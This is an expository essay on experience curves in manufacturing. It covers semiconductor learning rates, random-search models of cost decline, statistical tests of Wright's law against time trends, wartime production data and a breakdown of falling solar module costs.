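Economists wanted to know how quickly chipmakers learned and who benefited. The usual estimate was that costs fell 28% with each doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this figure to a magazine article and a government study based on a Morgan Stanley newsletter. The figure came from comparing average prices with total output, without controlling for anything else.

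Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, from chips that stored about 4,000 bits to chips that stored about 16 million. The firms' costs were secret, so the economists inferred them. They assumed that each firm chooses its output to maximize profit, given what its rivals produce. Under that assumption, a firm's markup depends on its market share and on how strongly buyers respond to price. Removing the markup from the market price leaves the firm's cost.

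On this basis the learning rate averaged 20%, ranging from 10% to 27% between types of chip. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival was in the same country. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so a firm usually learned more in total from its rivals' output than from its own.

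Rising yield, the share of chips that work, could explain most of a curve like this. Irwin and Klenow report that up to 90% of a new chip's early output may fail, and that the failure rate can later drop below 10%. A rise in yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of silicon per working chip to one ninth, about the same reduction that a 20% learning rate gives after ten doublings of cumulative output.

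When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with output, the average learning rate hardly changed, at 18%, but some estimates for individual generations of chips changed a lot. The rate dropped from 18% to 1% for one-megabit chips and rose from 19% to 32% for four-megabit chips. As with other experience curves, output and time moved too closely together to separate their effects. Irwin and Klenow also had no figures for research spending after production began, so their learning rate includes some improvement that came from that research. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which accounts for firms making several kinds of memory at once, finds smaller learning effects, which are strongest early in a chip's life.

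Little of this knowledge carried over to the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found a sizable benefit from earlier experience in only two of seven cases, and seven firms without such experience successfully entered the market for 64-kilobit chips. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) did find that firms with experience of one process generation were more likely to adopt the next, but that older experience made no difference.

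A 20% learning curve fits the cost of a single chip over its production life, but it is too slow to explain the industry's long-run fall in costs. At that rate, a ten-million-fold fall would take about 72 doublings of cumulative output. Even starting from the first transistor ever made, this would require many times more transistors than the world had produced by 1995. As with rockets, most of the long-run decline came from moving to new generations of the technology.

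### Were the steps ordinary?

Much of this work was ordinary in Hollander's sense, meaning that skilled people would have thought it fairly easy beforehand. Finding the machine that sheds particles or adjusting an etching time takes skill and patience, but not a breakthrough. Most of the improvements were surely of this kind.

Some steps departed sharply from ordinary practice. In the late 1950s, transistor makers removed the oxide that formed on silicon during processing because they considered it dirty. Jean Hoerni, at the chipmaker Fairchild, proposed leaving it in place to protect the sensitive junctions underneath. His planar process gave transistors a flat, insulated surface, and his colleague Robert Noyce realized that metal lines across that surface could connect many transistors on one piece of silicon. This idea led to the integrated circuit, and therefore to everything Moore plotted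 after the first point on his graph.

The chemically amplified resist is a later example. Fabs wanted to use 248-nanometre light, but available lamps were dim at that wavelength, and in an ordinary resist each particle of light causes at most one chemical change. In the early 1980s Hiroshi Ito, Grant Willson and Jean Fréchet, working at IBM, designed a resist in which light releases an acid. Each acid molecule then causes hundreds of changes while the wafer bakes. Tuning the older resists would not have produced this one, because its chemistry was different.

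Both inventions needed ordinary engineering before they were useful. Moore recalled that Hoerni's idea went untried for a couple of years because it required four aligned masks, and Fairchild's camera, which Noyce had built with movie lenses, could produce only three. Traces of certain chemicals in factory air neutralized the acid in the new resists, so fabs had to learn to filter them out.

Nobody can divide the total neatly between the two kinds of work. Mollick (2006) lists "technical innovation" as a source of density separate from die size, line width and clever design, but the categories overlap. Moore counted the gains from shorter wavelengths as finer lines, although those wavelengths depended on a new kind of resist. His "cleverness" includes both tidier layouts and the charge-coupled device, whose inventors later shared a Nobel Prize. Progress might also have continued without a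 particular invention, since laboratories were working on printing with electron beams and X-rays as well.

The claim that every step was unremarkable is therefore false for chips, but competent engineers did produce very large gains between inventions and made the inventions usable. An AI that could do only this kind of work could have contributed a great deal, but someone else would have had to invent the planar process. The AI would also have needed expensive equipment. According to Moore, a typical machine for a fab cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million by the late 1990s.

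### The industry roadmap

A lens that can print finer features is of little use without a resist that can record the image, masks that are accurate enough and inspection tools that can detect the defects. Different companies made these products, and each had to start work years before it could sell anything. A resist maker that finished three years before the other products were ready would have had no customers.

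In the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, began publishing a roadmap to deal with this problem. Committees of engineers set target dates for each generation of chips, up to 15 years ahead, and worked out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve by then. The edition that Moore discussed in 1995 ran to 2010. Associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade.

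The yield chapter of the roadmap's 2003 edition, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) posted online, has a section on defect budgets. These budgets turned a general target into a task for a single supplier. Defect densities add up, so a fab can divide the total it can tolerate among its steps. If the limit is 0.1 fatal defects per cm² and the process has 500 steps, each step's equal share is 0.0002 per cm², or about one defect per seven 300-millimetre wafers. A company that makes etching machines can design and test for that number without knowing anything about the other steps.

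American chipmakers also shared research that supported the shared plan. They had formed a consortium called Sematech in 1987, with government money, to improve manufacturing technology. In *Sematech*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) note that the spillovers they had measured in memory chips may justify this kind of public support.

The targets also affected the trend they described. Chipmakers worked to meet the dates because they feared falling behind competitors who did. In the late 1990s several met the targets early, so later editions set earlier dates. A smooth curve from these years therefore partly reflects firms keeping to a schedule, which makes it weaker evidence that progress is naturally smooth.

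The roadmap set targets without always identifying how to meet them. Its tables marked in red any requirement with no known manufacturable solution, and whole columns were red for dates a few years ahead. Engineers called this the red brick wall. For most of the period, they kept finding solutions as the dates approached, either by refining existing methods or by inventing new ones.

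## Models of why small improvements give a steady curve, 1986–2011

The histories of oil refining and chips show engineers finding one improvement after another, but they do not explain why the combined effect should follow Wright's law. Thousands of unrelated repairs and adjustments could just as well have produced a curve that flattened after five years. Arrow's model does not explain it either, because he assumed Wright's formula. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, complained that existing theories either disagreed with the evidence or assumed what they were meant to explain. He proposed that the curve comes from random search.

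### Keeping the best of many random draws

Suppose a manufacturer tries random methods of making a part. The original method costs 1, and each new one is equally likely to cost any amount between 0 and 1. The manufacturer adopts a new method only if it costs less than the current one. After m trials, the cost is therefore the lowest of m random numbers.

The average of that lowest number is easy to find. The m numbers cut the line from 0 to 1 into m + 1 gaps. No gap is special, so they all have the same average length, and the lowest number is the length of the first gap:

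average cost after m trials = 1/(m + 1)

After 9 trials the average cost is 0.1, and after 99 it is 0.01. The manufacturer needs 199 trials in total, about twice as many, to halve it to 0.005. This is Wright's law with trials in place of production, at a learning rate close to 50%.

Two effects combine to give this result. A successful trial halves the current cost on average, whatever that cost is. But successes become rarer as the cost falls, because a random draw falls below a current cost of c with probability c. At a cost of 0.5, one trial in two succeeds on average, and at 0.01, only one in a hundred.

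Muth pointed out that random search also fits several irregular features of real cost data. Improvement often starts more slowly than the later curve would suggest. In the formula above, going from one trial to two lowers the average cost by 33%, while going from 10 to 20 lowers it by 48%. Cost reduction also eventually stops, as it would if the set of possible methods were fixed and the manufacturer had found the best one. Improvements also come irregularly. In the simple case, a manufacturer who makes 1,000 trials can expect only seven or eight improvements.

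In this model, a single part improves in a few large steps with long waits between them, and only the average over many such histories is smooth. A product with many parts improves in smaller steps because each part is only a small share of the total cost. If a product has 100 independent parts of equal cost, halving the cost of one lowers the total by just 0.5%, and hundreds of these changes together make a fairly smooth curve.

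A learning rate of 50% is much too high for most products, but that rate follows from assuming that all costs are equally likely. The slope depends on how scarce very cheap methods are. If the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, the cost falls in proportion to m^(−1/γ) once m is large. Equally likely costs correspond to a γ of 1, while a γ of 3 gives a learning rate of about 21%. If no method costs less than 0.2, the curve flattens at 0.2.

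### Recipes whose steps interact

Real parts and operations affect one another, as when a thinner wafer saves silicon but breaks more often. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 1998; journal version 2000) added such interactions to the search. It describes production by its "recipe", a complete account of the engineering process. Each operation has several possible methods, and changing the method for one can alter the cost of others.

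Auerswald and his co-authors simulated learning on the shop floor with this model and matched real experience curves when they chose the right parameter values. This is weak support, because the model had six parameters and could therefore fit many smoothly falling curves. The parameters included the length of the production run, the output between attempted changes, and the number of ways to do each operation. The simulations also gave no formula for how the slope depends on the interactions.

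### A formula for the slope

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, final version 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues simplified the recipe model until they could derive such a formula.

The model describes a product with n components. Changing any one of them forces changes in d − 1 others, and these d components form a cluster. In each trial, the inventor picks a component at random and draws new random costs for its cluster, accepting them only if their sum is lower than the old sum.

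With a cluster of two, the possible pairs of new costs fill a square with sides of length 1. If the old costs add up to C, and C is at most 1, the pairs that add up to less than C fill a triangle in one corner, and the triangle's area, C²/2, is the chance of success. With a cluster of three, the square becomes a cube and the triangle becomes a pyramid with a volume of C³/6. For a cluster of d, the chance is C^d/d!, where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. Halving the cost of a cluster makes the next success 2^d times rarer, because all d new costs have to be low at once.

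A success still saves a constant proportion of the cluster's cost, 1/(d + 1) on average. The average saving per trial is the chance of success times the size of the saving. For the cost c of the whole product, this makes it proportional to c^d times c:

dc/dt = −K·c^(d+1)

Here t is the number of trials and K is a constant that depends on n and d. When t is large, cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/d). The same result follows without calculus, because if successes become 2^d times rarer whenever the cost halves, each halving takes 2^d times as many trials as the one before.

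With a d of 3, each halving takes eight times as many trials as the last, so the total number of trials has to double three times to cut the cost in half. One doubling then leaves 2^(−1/3), or 79%, of the cost, a learning rate of about 21%. Larger clusters make improvement much slower:

| Cluster size (d) | Learning rate | Increase in total trials for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10-fold |
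| 2 | 29% | 100-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000-fold |
| 4 | 16% | 10,000-fold |
| 10 | 7% | 10-billion-fold |

These figures assume that all costs are equally likely. In general the exponent is 1/(γd), so the same learning rate can come from large clusters or from scarce cheap options. Observed learning rates of 5% to 40% correspond to γd values from about 13.5 down to 1.4.

The number of components does not affect the eventual slope. A machine with 10,000 parts takes longer to reach that slope than one with ten, but it can then improve just as steeply if its clusters are no larger.

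The formula depends on the number of trials, which nobody has recorded. To get Wright's law from it, one must assume that trials increase in proportion to cumulative production, for example because a factory tries one change per thousand units. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that research spending, investment or time might be a better measure of trials, and that their model would fit any of these. The model therefore does not support learning by doing over the alternatives. In *Learning by Doing*, a review of the field, Thompson (2010) concludes that sustained productivity growth usually involves something other than passive learning.

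Even a small saving can be hard to find in this model. When the costs in a cluster of three add up to 0.15, only about one trial in 1,800 succeeds. In a product with hundreds of components, that success might lower total cost by a quarter of a percent. Whether a competent engineer could find it depends on how quickly they can test 1,800 options.

### The slowest component sets the pace

In most products, some components are more interconnected than others. Suppose that a new motor for a pump also requires a new shaft, housing and controller, while the filter can change without affecting anything else. The motor's cluster then has four components, and the filter's has one. If the motor and filter each start at half of the total cost and follow their own curves, then after ten doublings of the number of trials the filter costs about a thousandth of its original cost, while the motor still costs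 18% of its own. The motor now accounts for more than 99% of the remaining cost, so further work on the filter would barely reduce the total, and the pump's cost falls only about as fast as the motor's.

Engineers might have an easier way to improve the motor. If a new power supply would affect only itself and the motor, they could make the motor cheaper by changing the power supply, which has a cluster of two. McNerney and colleagues therefore rate each component by the smallest cluster that includes it. The component with the highest rating determines the long-run slope for the whole product.

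Such bottlenecks also affect how smooth the curve is. McNerney and colleagues simulated several seven-component designs, running each 50,000 times. In one design, four components shared the slowest rate of improvement, and the total cost fell fairly steadily because their good and bad luck averaged out. In another, one component improved much more slowly than the rest. Its cost eventually made up most of the total, which stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever a trial on that component succeeded. The timing of the drops differed from run to run.

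A sudden fall in a product's cost does not prove there was a breakthrough. The simulated inventor always picks at random and keeps whatever is cheaper, and this method produces both steady declines in cost and sudden drops.

McNerney and colleagues proposed, but did not carry out, a test of the theory using charts that engineers already use to record which parts of a design affect which others. One such chart covers 13 components of a car's brake system. The test would be difficult because a chart of whole subsystems and a chart of individual parts can give different cluster sizes for the same machine, and because γ is hard to measure separately.

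### Building complicated circuits from simple ones

All of these models start with a complete, working product and make it cheaper. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004; published in a journal in 2006), Arthur and Polak asked whether a similar search could build something complicated from almost nothing.

Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. They usually started with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. They also gave the computer a list of useful functions, such as comparing or adding two numbers, with a table of the correct output for every possible input to each function.

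At each step, the computer picked up to 12 existing circuits and wired them together at random. It kept a new circuit that came closer to one of the listed functions than any earlier circuit had, or that did the same job with cheaper components. Each circuit it kept became a building block for later ones. A circuit did not have to be completely right to be kept. One that was meant to add two-bit numbers got the lowest digit wrong, and a later circuit added the parts that corrected it.

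The program built circuits that added four-bit numbers within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing according to Arthur in *An Experiment in Evolution*. With a shorter list of functions, chosen because they are useful for building adders, it built an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. Wiring up NAND gates at random would practically never have produced one, because more than 10^177,554 different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs as an eight-bit adder.

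The program succeeded because it had intermediate goals. One was the full adder, which adds two bits and a carry from the previous column, much as a person does for each column when adding long numbers by hand. When Arthur and Polak took the full adder off the shorter list, the program did not find even a two-bit adder in a million steps, although simpler functions were still on the list and the program still kept partial successes.

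Replacing the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size made the search less successful. A long and varied list of goals produced a wider range of circuits but slowed the search for any particular one, and some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a four-bit adder.

Arthur also describes long periods in which little happened, followed by bursts of progress once a key circuit appeared. For example, a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, followed soon after by two-, three- and four-bit adders.

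The experiment shows that blind search can build complicated things when somebody has supplied suitable intermediate goals. Arthur and Polak used their knowledge of how people build adders to choose the shorter list, but real inventors have no such list. Arthur suggests that radar might never have developed without radio and a need for radio communication, yet the people who wanted radios were not trying to develop radar. The list also stayed fixed, whereas new technologies create new needs. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, model a society's technologies as interacting with its needs, problems and goals.

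### What improvements need in order to accumulate

Small improvements accumulate in these models when the producer keeps every improvement, the parts are separable enough to change a few at a time, each trial gives a reliable measurement, and the intermediate versions are useful. A real factory may not meet these conditions.

The simulated producers never forget anything. Suppose instead that each trial brings a 1% chance of losing the best method, perhaps because the only technician who knew it retires, and that the manufacturer then has to start again at the original cost. In Muth's simple case, the average cost would settle at nearly 5% of the original, however many trials followed. Without forgetting, 1,000 trials bring it down to 0.1%. In an account from Chicago Booth, the economist Chad Syverson describes a car plant that somehow passed on what its first shift had learned. The second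 shift made fewer errors than the first from early on, although its workers were probably less experienced. Chipmakers, by contrast, lost some of their knowledge when they moved a process to another factory.

How separable the parts can be depends partly on physics. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) cites the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips that process information. To transfer power efficiently, engineers have to match the part that sends it to the part that receives it, so they cannot change one alone. They also have to give some parts several functions to keep the machine from becoming too large, and deal with side effects such as waste heat. Basnet and Magee report that performance improves by 3% to 65% a year, depending on the technology.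 They attribute the differences partly to such interactions and partly to how strongly performance depends on a design variable such as size. At least while Dennard scaling lasted, chips had fewer of these interactions, and their performance improved strongly as transistors shrank.

Improvements become harder to measure reliably as a product improves. In Muth's simple case, the average successful trial saves half of the current cost, so once the cost has fallen to 1% of the original, the average success saves 0.5% of the original. A measurement error of 1% of the original cost hardly matters at first, but it is now twice the size of the saving, and the manufacturer would adopt many changes that raise the cost. More trials would not help unless the measurements also improved, which is why noisy chip plants had to run experiments on thousands of wafers. A precise measurement can still leave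 out something important, as the count of labour hours per Liberty ship left out cracks in the hull.

Intermediate versions have to be useful because somebody has to pay for them. Refiners could sell gasoline from every improved version of the Burton process, so each improvement helped to pay for the next. Houdry and his backers had to fund nine years of work before his process reached commercial use. Without that funding, his process would have failed as the two-bit adder did, because its intermediate versions earned no reward.

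### Directed research and new designs

Unlike the designer in McNerney and colleagues' model, engineers do not try things at random. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better than a random one. In *How learning by doing is done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied 27 problems that affected two new kinds of production machine in their first years of use, and found that much of the learning was discovering what the problems were. A team that knows why a machine jams has far fewer options to consider than one that changes settings blindly. In *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, Bohn (2005) describes how Frederick Taylor built up knowledge of manufacturing by breaking problems into parts, fitting equations and running systematic experiments.

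Directed search could even change the shape of the curve. Suppose that engineers always start from the current design, and that each variation they try costs between 10% less and 10% more, with every value equally likely. Half of the trials then succeed, with an average saving of 5%, so the cost falls by an average of 2.5% per trial. It halves about every 27 trials for as long as they continue, an exponential decline much faster than under Wright's law. Small steps therefore produce Wright's law only if improvements also become harder to find. In the search models, this happens because each new trial is assumed to ignore everything learned so far. Real engineers may find improvements harder to make for other reasons, such as having fixed the easy problems first.

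The other large omission from these models is new designs. Muth assumes a fixed set of possible methods, and McNerney and colleagues assume that the pattern of interactions never changes. Arthur points out in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* that a jet engine is not the result of many small changes to a piston engine. A new design brings a new set of options to search, often with different clusters and a different slope. In his book *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’*, Robert Solow handles this by combining continuous improvement, which lowers the labour needed per unit fairly smoothly, with separate innovations that arrive at random and lower it in jumps. His model resembles the records for oil cracking and chips more closely than a single search does, but it does not explain where the innovations come from.

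New components can also enlarge the search. If a product may include or leave out each of 20 components, there are about a million possible combinations, and every additional component doubles the number. In Muth's simple case, twice as many trials halve the cost, so each new component would also halve the cost if somebody could test every combination. Jones (2022) proves more generally that economic growth can be exponential even when exceptionally good ideas are very rare, if the number of combinations that people try grows fast enough.

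*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as a search through a given set of possibilities, much as Muth did ten years later, but adds basic research, which improves the set. If both continue at a constant level, basic knowledge determines how fast technology improves in the long run, and applied research determines only how far practice lags behind that knowledge. In this model, hiring more engineers to improve existing products would narrow the gap and speed up progress temporarily, but technology would then improve no faster than before.

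## Testing the curves and breaking down cost declines, 2013–2025

A formula can fit past costs closely and still forecast badly. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues published what they described as the first statistically rigorous comparison of Wright's law with rival formulas. They used hindcasting, which means choosing a past year, fitting each formula only to data from before that year, and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. They repeated this for many starting years in 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors and solar panels, with 10 to 39 years of data on each.

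They tested six formulas. Two use cumulative production, as Wright did, and one of these adds a one-year delay. The generalized Moore's law uses only time. Goddard's 1982 formula uses only annual production, on the view that economies of scale lower costs. The last two combine cumulative production with either annual production or time.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the generalized Moore's law was close behind. It did worse mainly at long horizons, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information that annual production lacks. But it wasn't much worse, so economies of scale could account for a good part of the pattern.

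Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer and refined cane sugar were among the easiest products to forecast.

Wright's law also had an advantage in the hindcasts. It forecasts cost at a given level of cumulative production, so predicting the cost in a given year requires a production forecast first. The hindcasts used the known production figures instead, so the law's narrow win is only weak evidence that it would predict future costs better.

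Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Nagy and his co-authors measured them on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of double the true cost counted as the same size of error as a forecast of half. The square root of the typical error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year. For electricity from home solar systems, they used the generalized Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges describe a typical error, so the true cost could easily fall outside them.

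The formula that combined time with cumulative production fit past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The failure is informative because this is the formula one would use to separate cost declines due to experience from those that would have happened anyway.

### Sahal's identity

The two laws perform alike because, as Sahal pointed out in 1979, if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g while cost falls exponentially at rate m, the data automatically fit Wright's law, with w = m/g.

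For example, if cumulative production grows by 25% a year and cost falls by 10% a year, cumulative production doubles every 3.1 years. Over that time, cost falls to about 72% of its starting level (0.9^3.1 ≈ 0.72), so the learning rate is about 28%. The calculation gives the same result whether workers learned from each unit, a supplier invented a better machine, or the price of an input happened to fall for twenty years.

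Nagy and colleagues measured m, g and w separately for each technology and found that w was nearly always close to m/g. Two exponential trends with no causal link between them would therefore produce roughly the Wright's law seen in their data. But Wright's law could also be the cause of one of those trends, and the match between w and m/g is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The identity also makes some learning rates look odd. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used for their 2017 study of forecasts, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, and its exponent of 0.849 corresponds to a learning rate of 44%. Isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, became only about 4% cheaper each year, yet its exponent of 1.677 corresponds to a learning rate of 69%. Chemical companies had not learned faster than chipmakers. Their output was growing by only about 2% a year, so each doubling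 took some thirty years at that pace, and a lot of slow progress fits into thirty years. (The method for estimating production before the data begin also raises the exponent for slow-growing products.)

Annual production is often irregular, but adding up all past years smooths it so much that cumulative production grows at a fairly steady rate and closely tracks the passage of time. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate rule for the size of this effect. If production grows at about 10% a year with random ups and downs, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only about 22% as much as that of annual production. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate was about 26 percentage points for annual production and 4 for cumulative production.

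This is why the combined formula failed. When two explanatory variables rise together almost perfectly, a regression can attribute nearly all of the effect to either one, or even assign a large positive effect to one and a large negative effect to the other, and still fit the past data. The forecast then goes badly wrong as soon as the two variables stop rising together.

Distinguishing Wright's law from the generalized Moore's law requires cases where production suddenly speeds up or slows down. If solar production began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while the generalized Moore's law would predict no change in the rate of decline. The database behind the 2013 comparison had too few such cases.

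### How uncertain a forecast should be

Most people who use experience curves draw a single line into the future. Lafond and colleagues wanted a range with known odds. They assumed that each year's change in the logarithm of cost equals −w times the change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a product that gets ahead of its curve has no tendency to fall back to it. In the simplest case, where cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the expected squared error is

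σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of one year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m, in this formula, is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the slope. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it grows faster because that error repeats every year. With five past changes, the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years, and at twenty years the second is four times the first.

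They tested the method on 51 products, and the errors were about as large as a slightly more complicated version of this formula predicted. Wright's law again did only slightly better than the generalized Moore's law, and the errors of the two tended to be similar in size and direction. Alberth had reported in 2008 that experience curves forecast far better than time trends, but neither of these larger comparisons supports that.

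Prices do tend to fall as cumulative production grows, but much less regularly than the straight lines on most charts suggest. For solar modules, their figures imply a central forecast of a 70% price fall over ten years if cumulative production keeps growing by about 37% a year, with a 95% range from about 3% to about 91%. The range is this wide despite four decades of data because solar prices fluctuate more than most. Only five of the 51 products had larger yearly shocks.

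The sample also favors experience curves, because much of it comes from curves that researchers had already chosen to publish. Lafond and colleagues warn that this creates a strong bias. They also caution that no causal link has been established between cumulative production and cost, although the correlation is well established.

### Nordhaus's objection

Sahal's identity shows that experience might have no effect. The economist William Nordhaus went further, arguing that the usual method normally exaggerates any effect experience does have. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) sets out his argument in a few equations.

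Suppose that cost falls for two reasons. Outside progress lowers it at a rate a, whatever the industry produces, and experience lowers it by b times the growth rate of cumulative production, g. Call the total rate of decline m again:

m = a + b·g

Production also grows for two reasons. Demand would grow at a rate d even at a constant price, and each 1% fall in price adds about ε% to sales:

g = d + ε·m

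Solving these for the slope that a researcher would measure gives

w = m/g = (a + b·d)/(d + ε·a)

If there is no outside progress, a is zero and w equals b, so the experience curve measures the true effect of experience. Otherwise w is larger than b, as long as b·ε is less than 1, which must hold anyway for the model to give sensible growth rates.

The earlier example can arise without any learning. Suppose outside progress cuts costs by 10% a year, sales rise in inverse proportion to price, and demand grows by another 12.5% a year for other reasons. Production then grows by a factor of 1.125/0.9 = 1.25, or 25% a year, and a researcher will measure a learning rate of 28%. If a government paid to double production in the hope of cutting costs by 28%, costs would still fall by only 10% a year, as they would have without the spending.

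The objection shows that an ordinary experience curve cannot be evidence of an experience effect, though such an effect may still exist. Nordhaus tried adding a time trend to the regression to address this, but his estimates of the experience effect often changed more than tenfold and took values that made no sense, because experience and time moved together.

### The war as an experiment

Researchers needed an industry in which price hardly affected demand and production did not grow smoothly. Hundreds of industries met these conditions during the Second World War. In March 1942 the American War Production Board ranked its criteria for placing contracts. Speed of delivery came first, and price was not on the list. Orders rose sharply, levelled off and fell with military needs. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped dramatically by the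 following spring, yet the labour hours per car kept falling. This looks like an effect of accumulated experience, since neither the scale of production nor its growth could explain it.

A single armoured car is weak evidence, so Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected three data sets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, some of them from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products and draws on a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains contract price indices for branches of the War Department. For each data set, they estimated the effect of experience together with a time trend, which represents progress that would have happened at the same pace regardless of output.

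| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

The learning rates in the table are converted from their estimates. For labour hours, they first fitted an ordinary experience curve with no time trend and got 20% per doubling, the same figure Wright published in 1936. When they used month-to-month changes and allowed for the trend, the estimate fell to 14%. So Nordhaus was right about the direction of the error, but experience still had a substantial effect. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down* (2022), likewise concludes that experience and outside progress mattered roughly equally.

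The labour-hours result holds up under most of the study's checks, but the contract-price result is fragile. If the model allows each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappears, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Products also differed a great deal. The Quartermaster branch bought goods such as clothing, which American firms had made in quantity long before the war, and its prices rose. Mishina's earlier study of Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped improving once production slowed, unlike in the armoured car case.

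"Experience" here also includes more than practice on the factory floor. Wartime research spending grew quickly too, and the three authors had no monthly figures for it by product. Labour hours can also fall because a factory buys better equipment, as the Liberty shipyards did. The authors' work supports the claim that ordering more of a product can make it cheaper, for many products, but does not show how. Wartime factories also built mostly fixed designs, whereas solar panels and chips went through one new design after another.

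### Progress before production

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly without any commercial production, so production experience cannot be the only source of improvement. They attributed the improvements to research and development that created new materials, changed processes, and made features smaller. Chip engineers used all three methods, but they were also selling chips, so the semiconductor case could not show that improvement was possible without sales.

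Technologies can improve rapidly without production, as these 13 did, but these cases do not show how much production adds once it begins. A technology still in the laboratory may also have more easy improvements left than one that factories have refined for decades.

Production may also lower costs by encouraging research. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large chemical producer and found that cost followed cumulative production most closely for products on which the company had run research projects to improve the process. They argued that a company expecting to make more of a product has more to gain from lowering its cost, so it funds more research. On this account, an experience curve can appear even if workers learn nothing by repetition. Buying more of the product would still speed up progress, but only because the company would respond with more research.

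### Inside the price of a solar module

All of this work relates a technology's cost to how much of it has been produced, without modeling how production lowers the cost. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) wrote an equation for the cost of a silicon solar module, filled it in with data for 1980, 2001 and 2012, and calculated how much each variable had contributed to the decline.

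In a slightly rearranged form, the cost per watt is proportional to

(1/(η·y)) · (silicon + other materials + plant costs)

where η is the module's efficiency, the share of sunlight that it turns into electricity, and y is the yield. The terms in the second bracket are costs per unit of cell area. Silicon cost depends on the thickness of the wafer, how much silicon the factory wastes in cutting it, and the price of silicon. Plant costs are those that the authors expected to fall in larger factories: labour, electricity, maintenance and the wearing out of equipment.

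The cost of solar modules fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, a 27-fold drop. Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, and yield from 75% to 95%. Wafers thinned from 500 to 180 micrometres, and factories more than doubled the share of silicon that ended up in the wafer. The price of silicon fell from $126 to $26 a kilogram. A typical plant's annual output grew from 1 megawatt of modules to 1,000.

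Kavlak and colleagues attribute almost 25% of the decline over the whole period to efficiency. Their equation and inputs also allow a calculation of approximate shares for everything else, separately for the years before and after 2001:

| Change | Share of the $25.0 fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the $3.0 fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher module efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Lower cost of other materials | 22% | 14% |
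| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per unit of area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |

The calculation divides the fall in each part of the cost among its causes in proportion to the logarithms of their effects. It assumes that cells cover 90% of a module. Larger wafers reduce the cost per watt because the model counts plant costs per wafer, so a bigger wafer spreads the same labour over more watts.

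No single change dominates the first period. Between 1980 and 2012, the cost of the silicon in a watt of module fell by a factor of about 73 because several moderate gains multiplied together, as with finer lines on chips. The amount of silicon used per unit of area fell by a factor of 6.3, and its price per kilogram fell by a factor of 4.8. Efficiency contributed a further factor of 1.9, and yield 1.3.

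Efficiency comes first partly because a module that is 1% more efficient produces 1% more watts from the same silicon, glass and labour, which lowers nearly the whole cost per watt by 1%. Using less silicon lowers only the silicon cost, and further savings became less valuable as engineers reduced that cost. On these figures, silicon fell from about 38% of the total cost in 1980 to 14% in 2012, so using 1% less of it cut the total by 0.38% at first and by 0.14% later.

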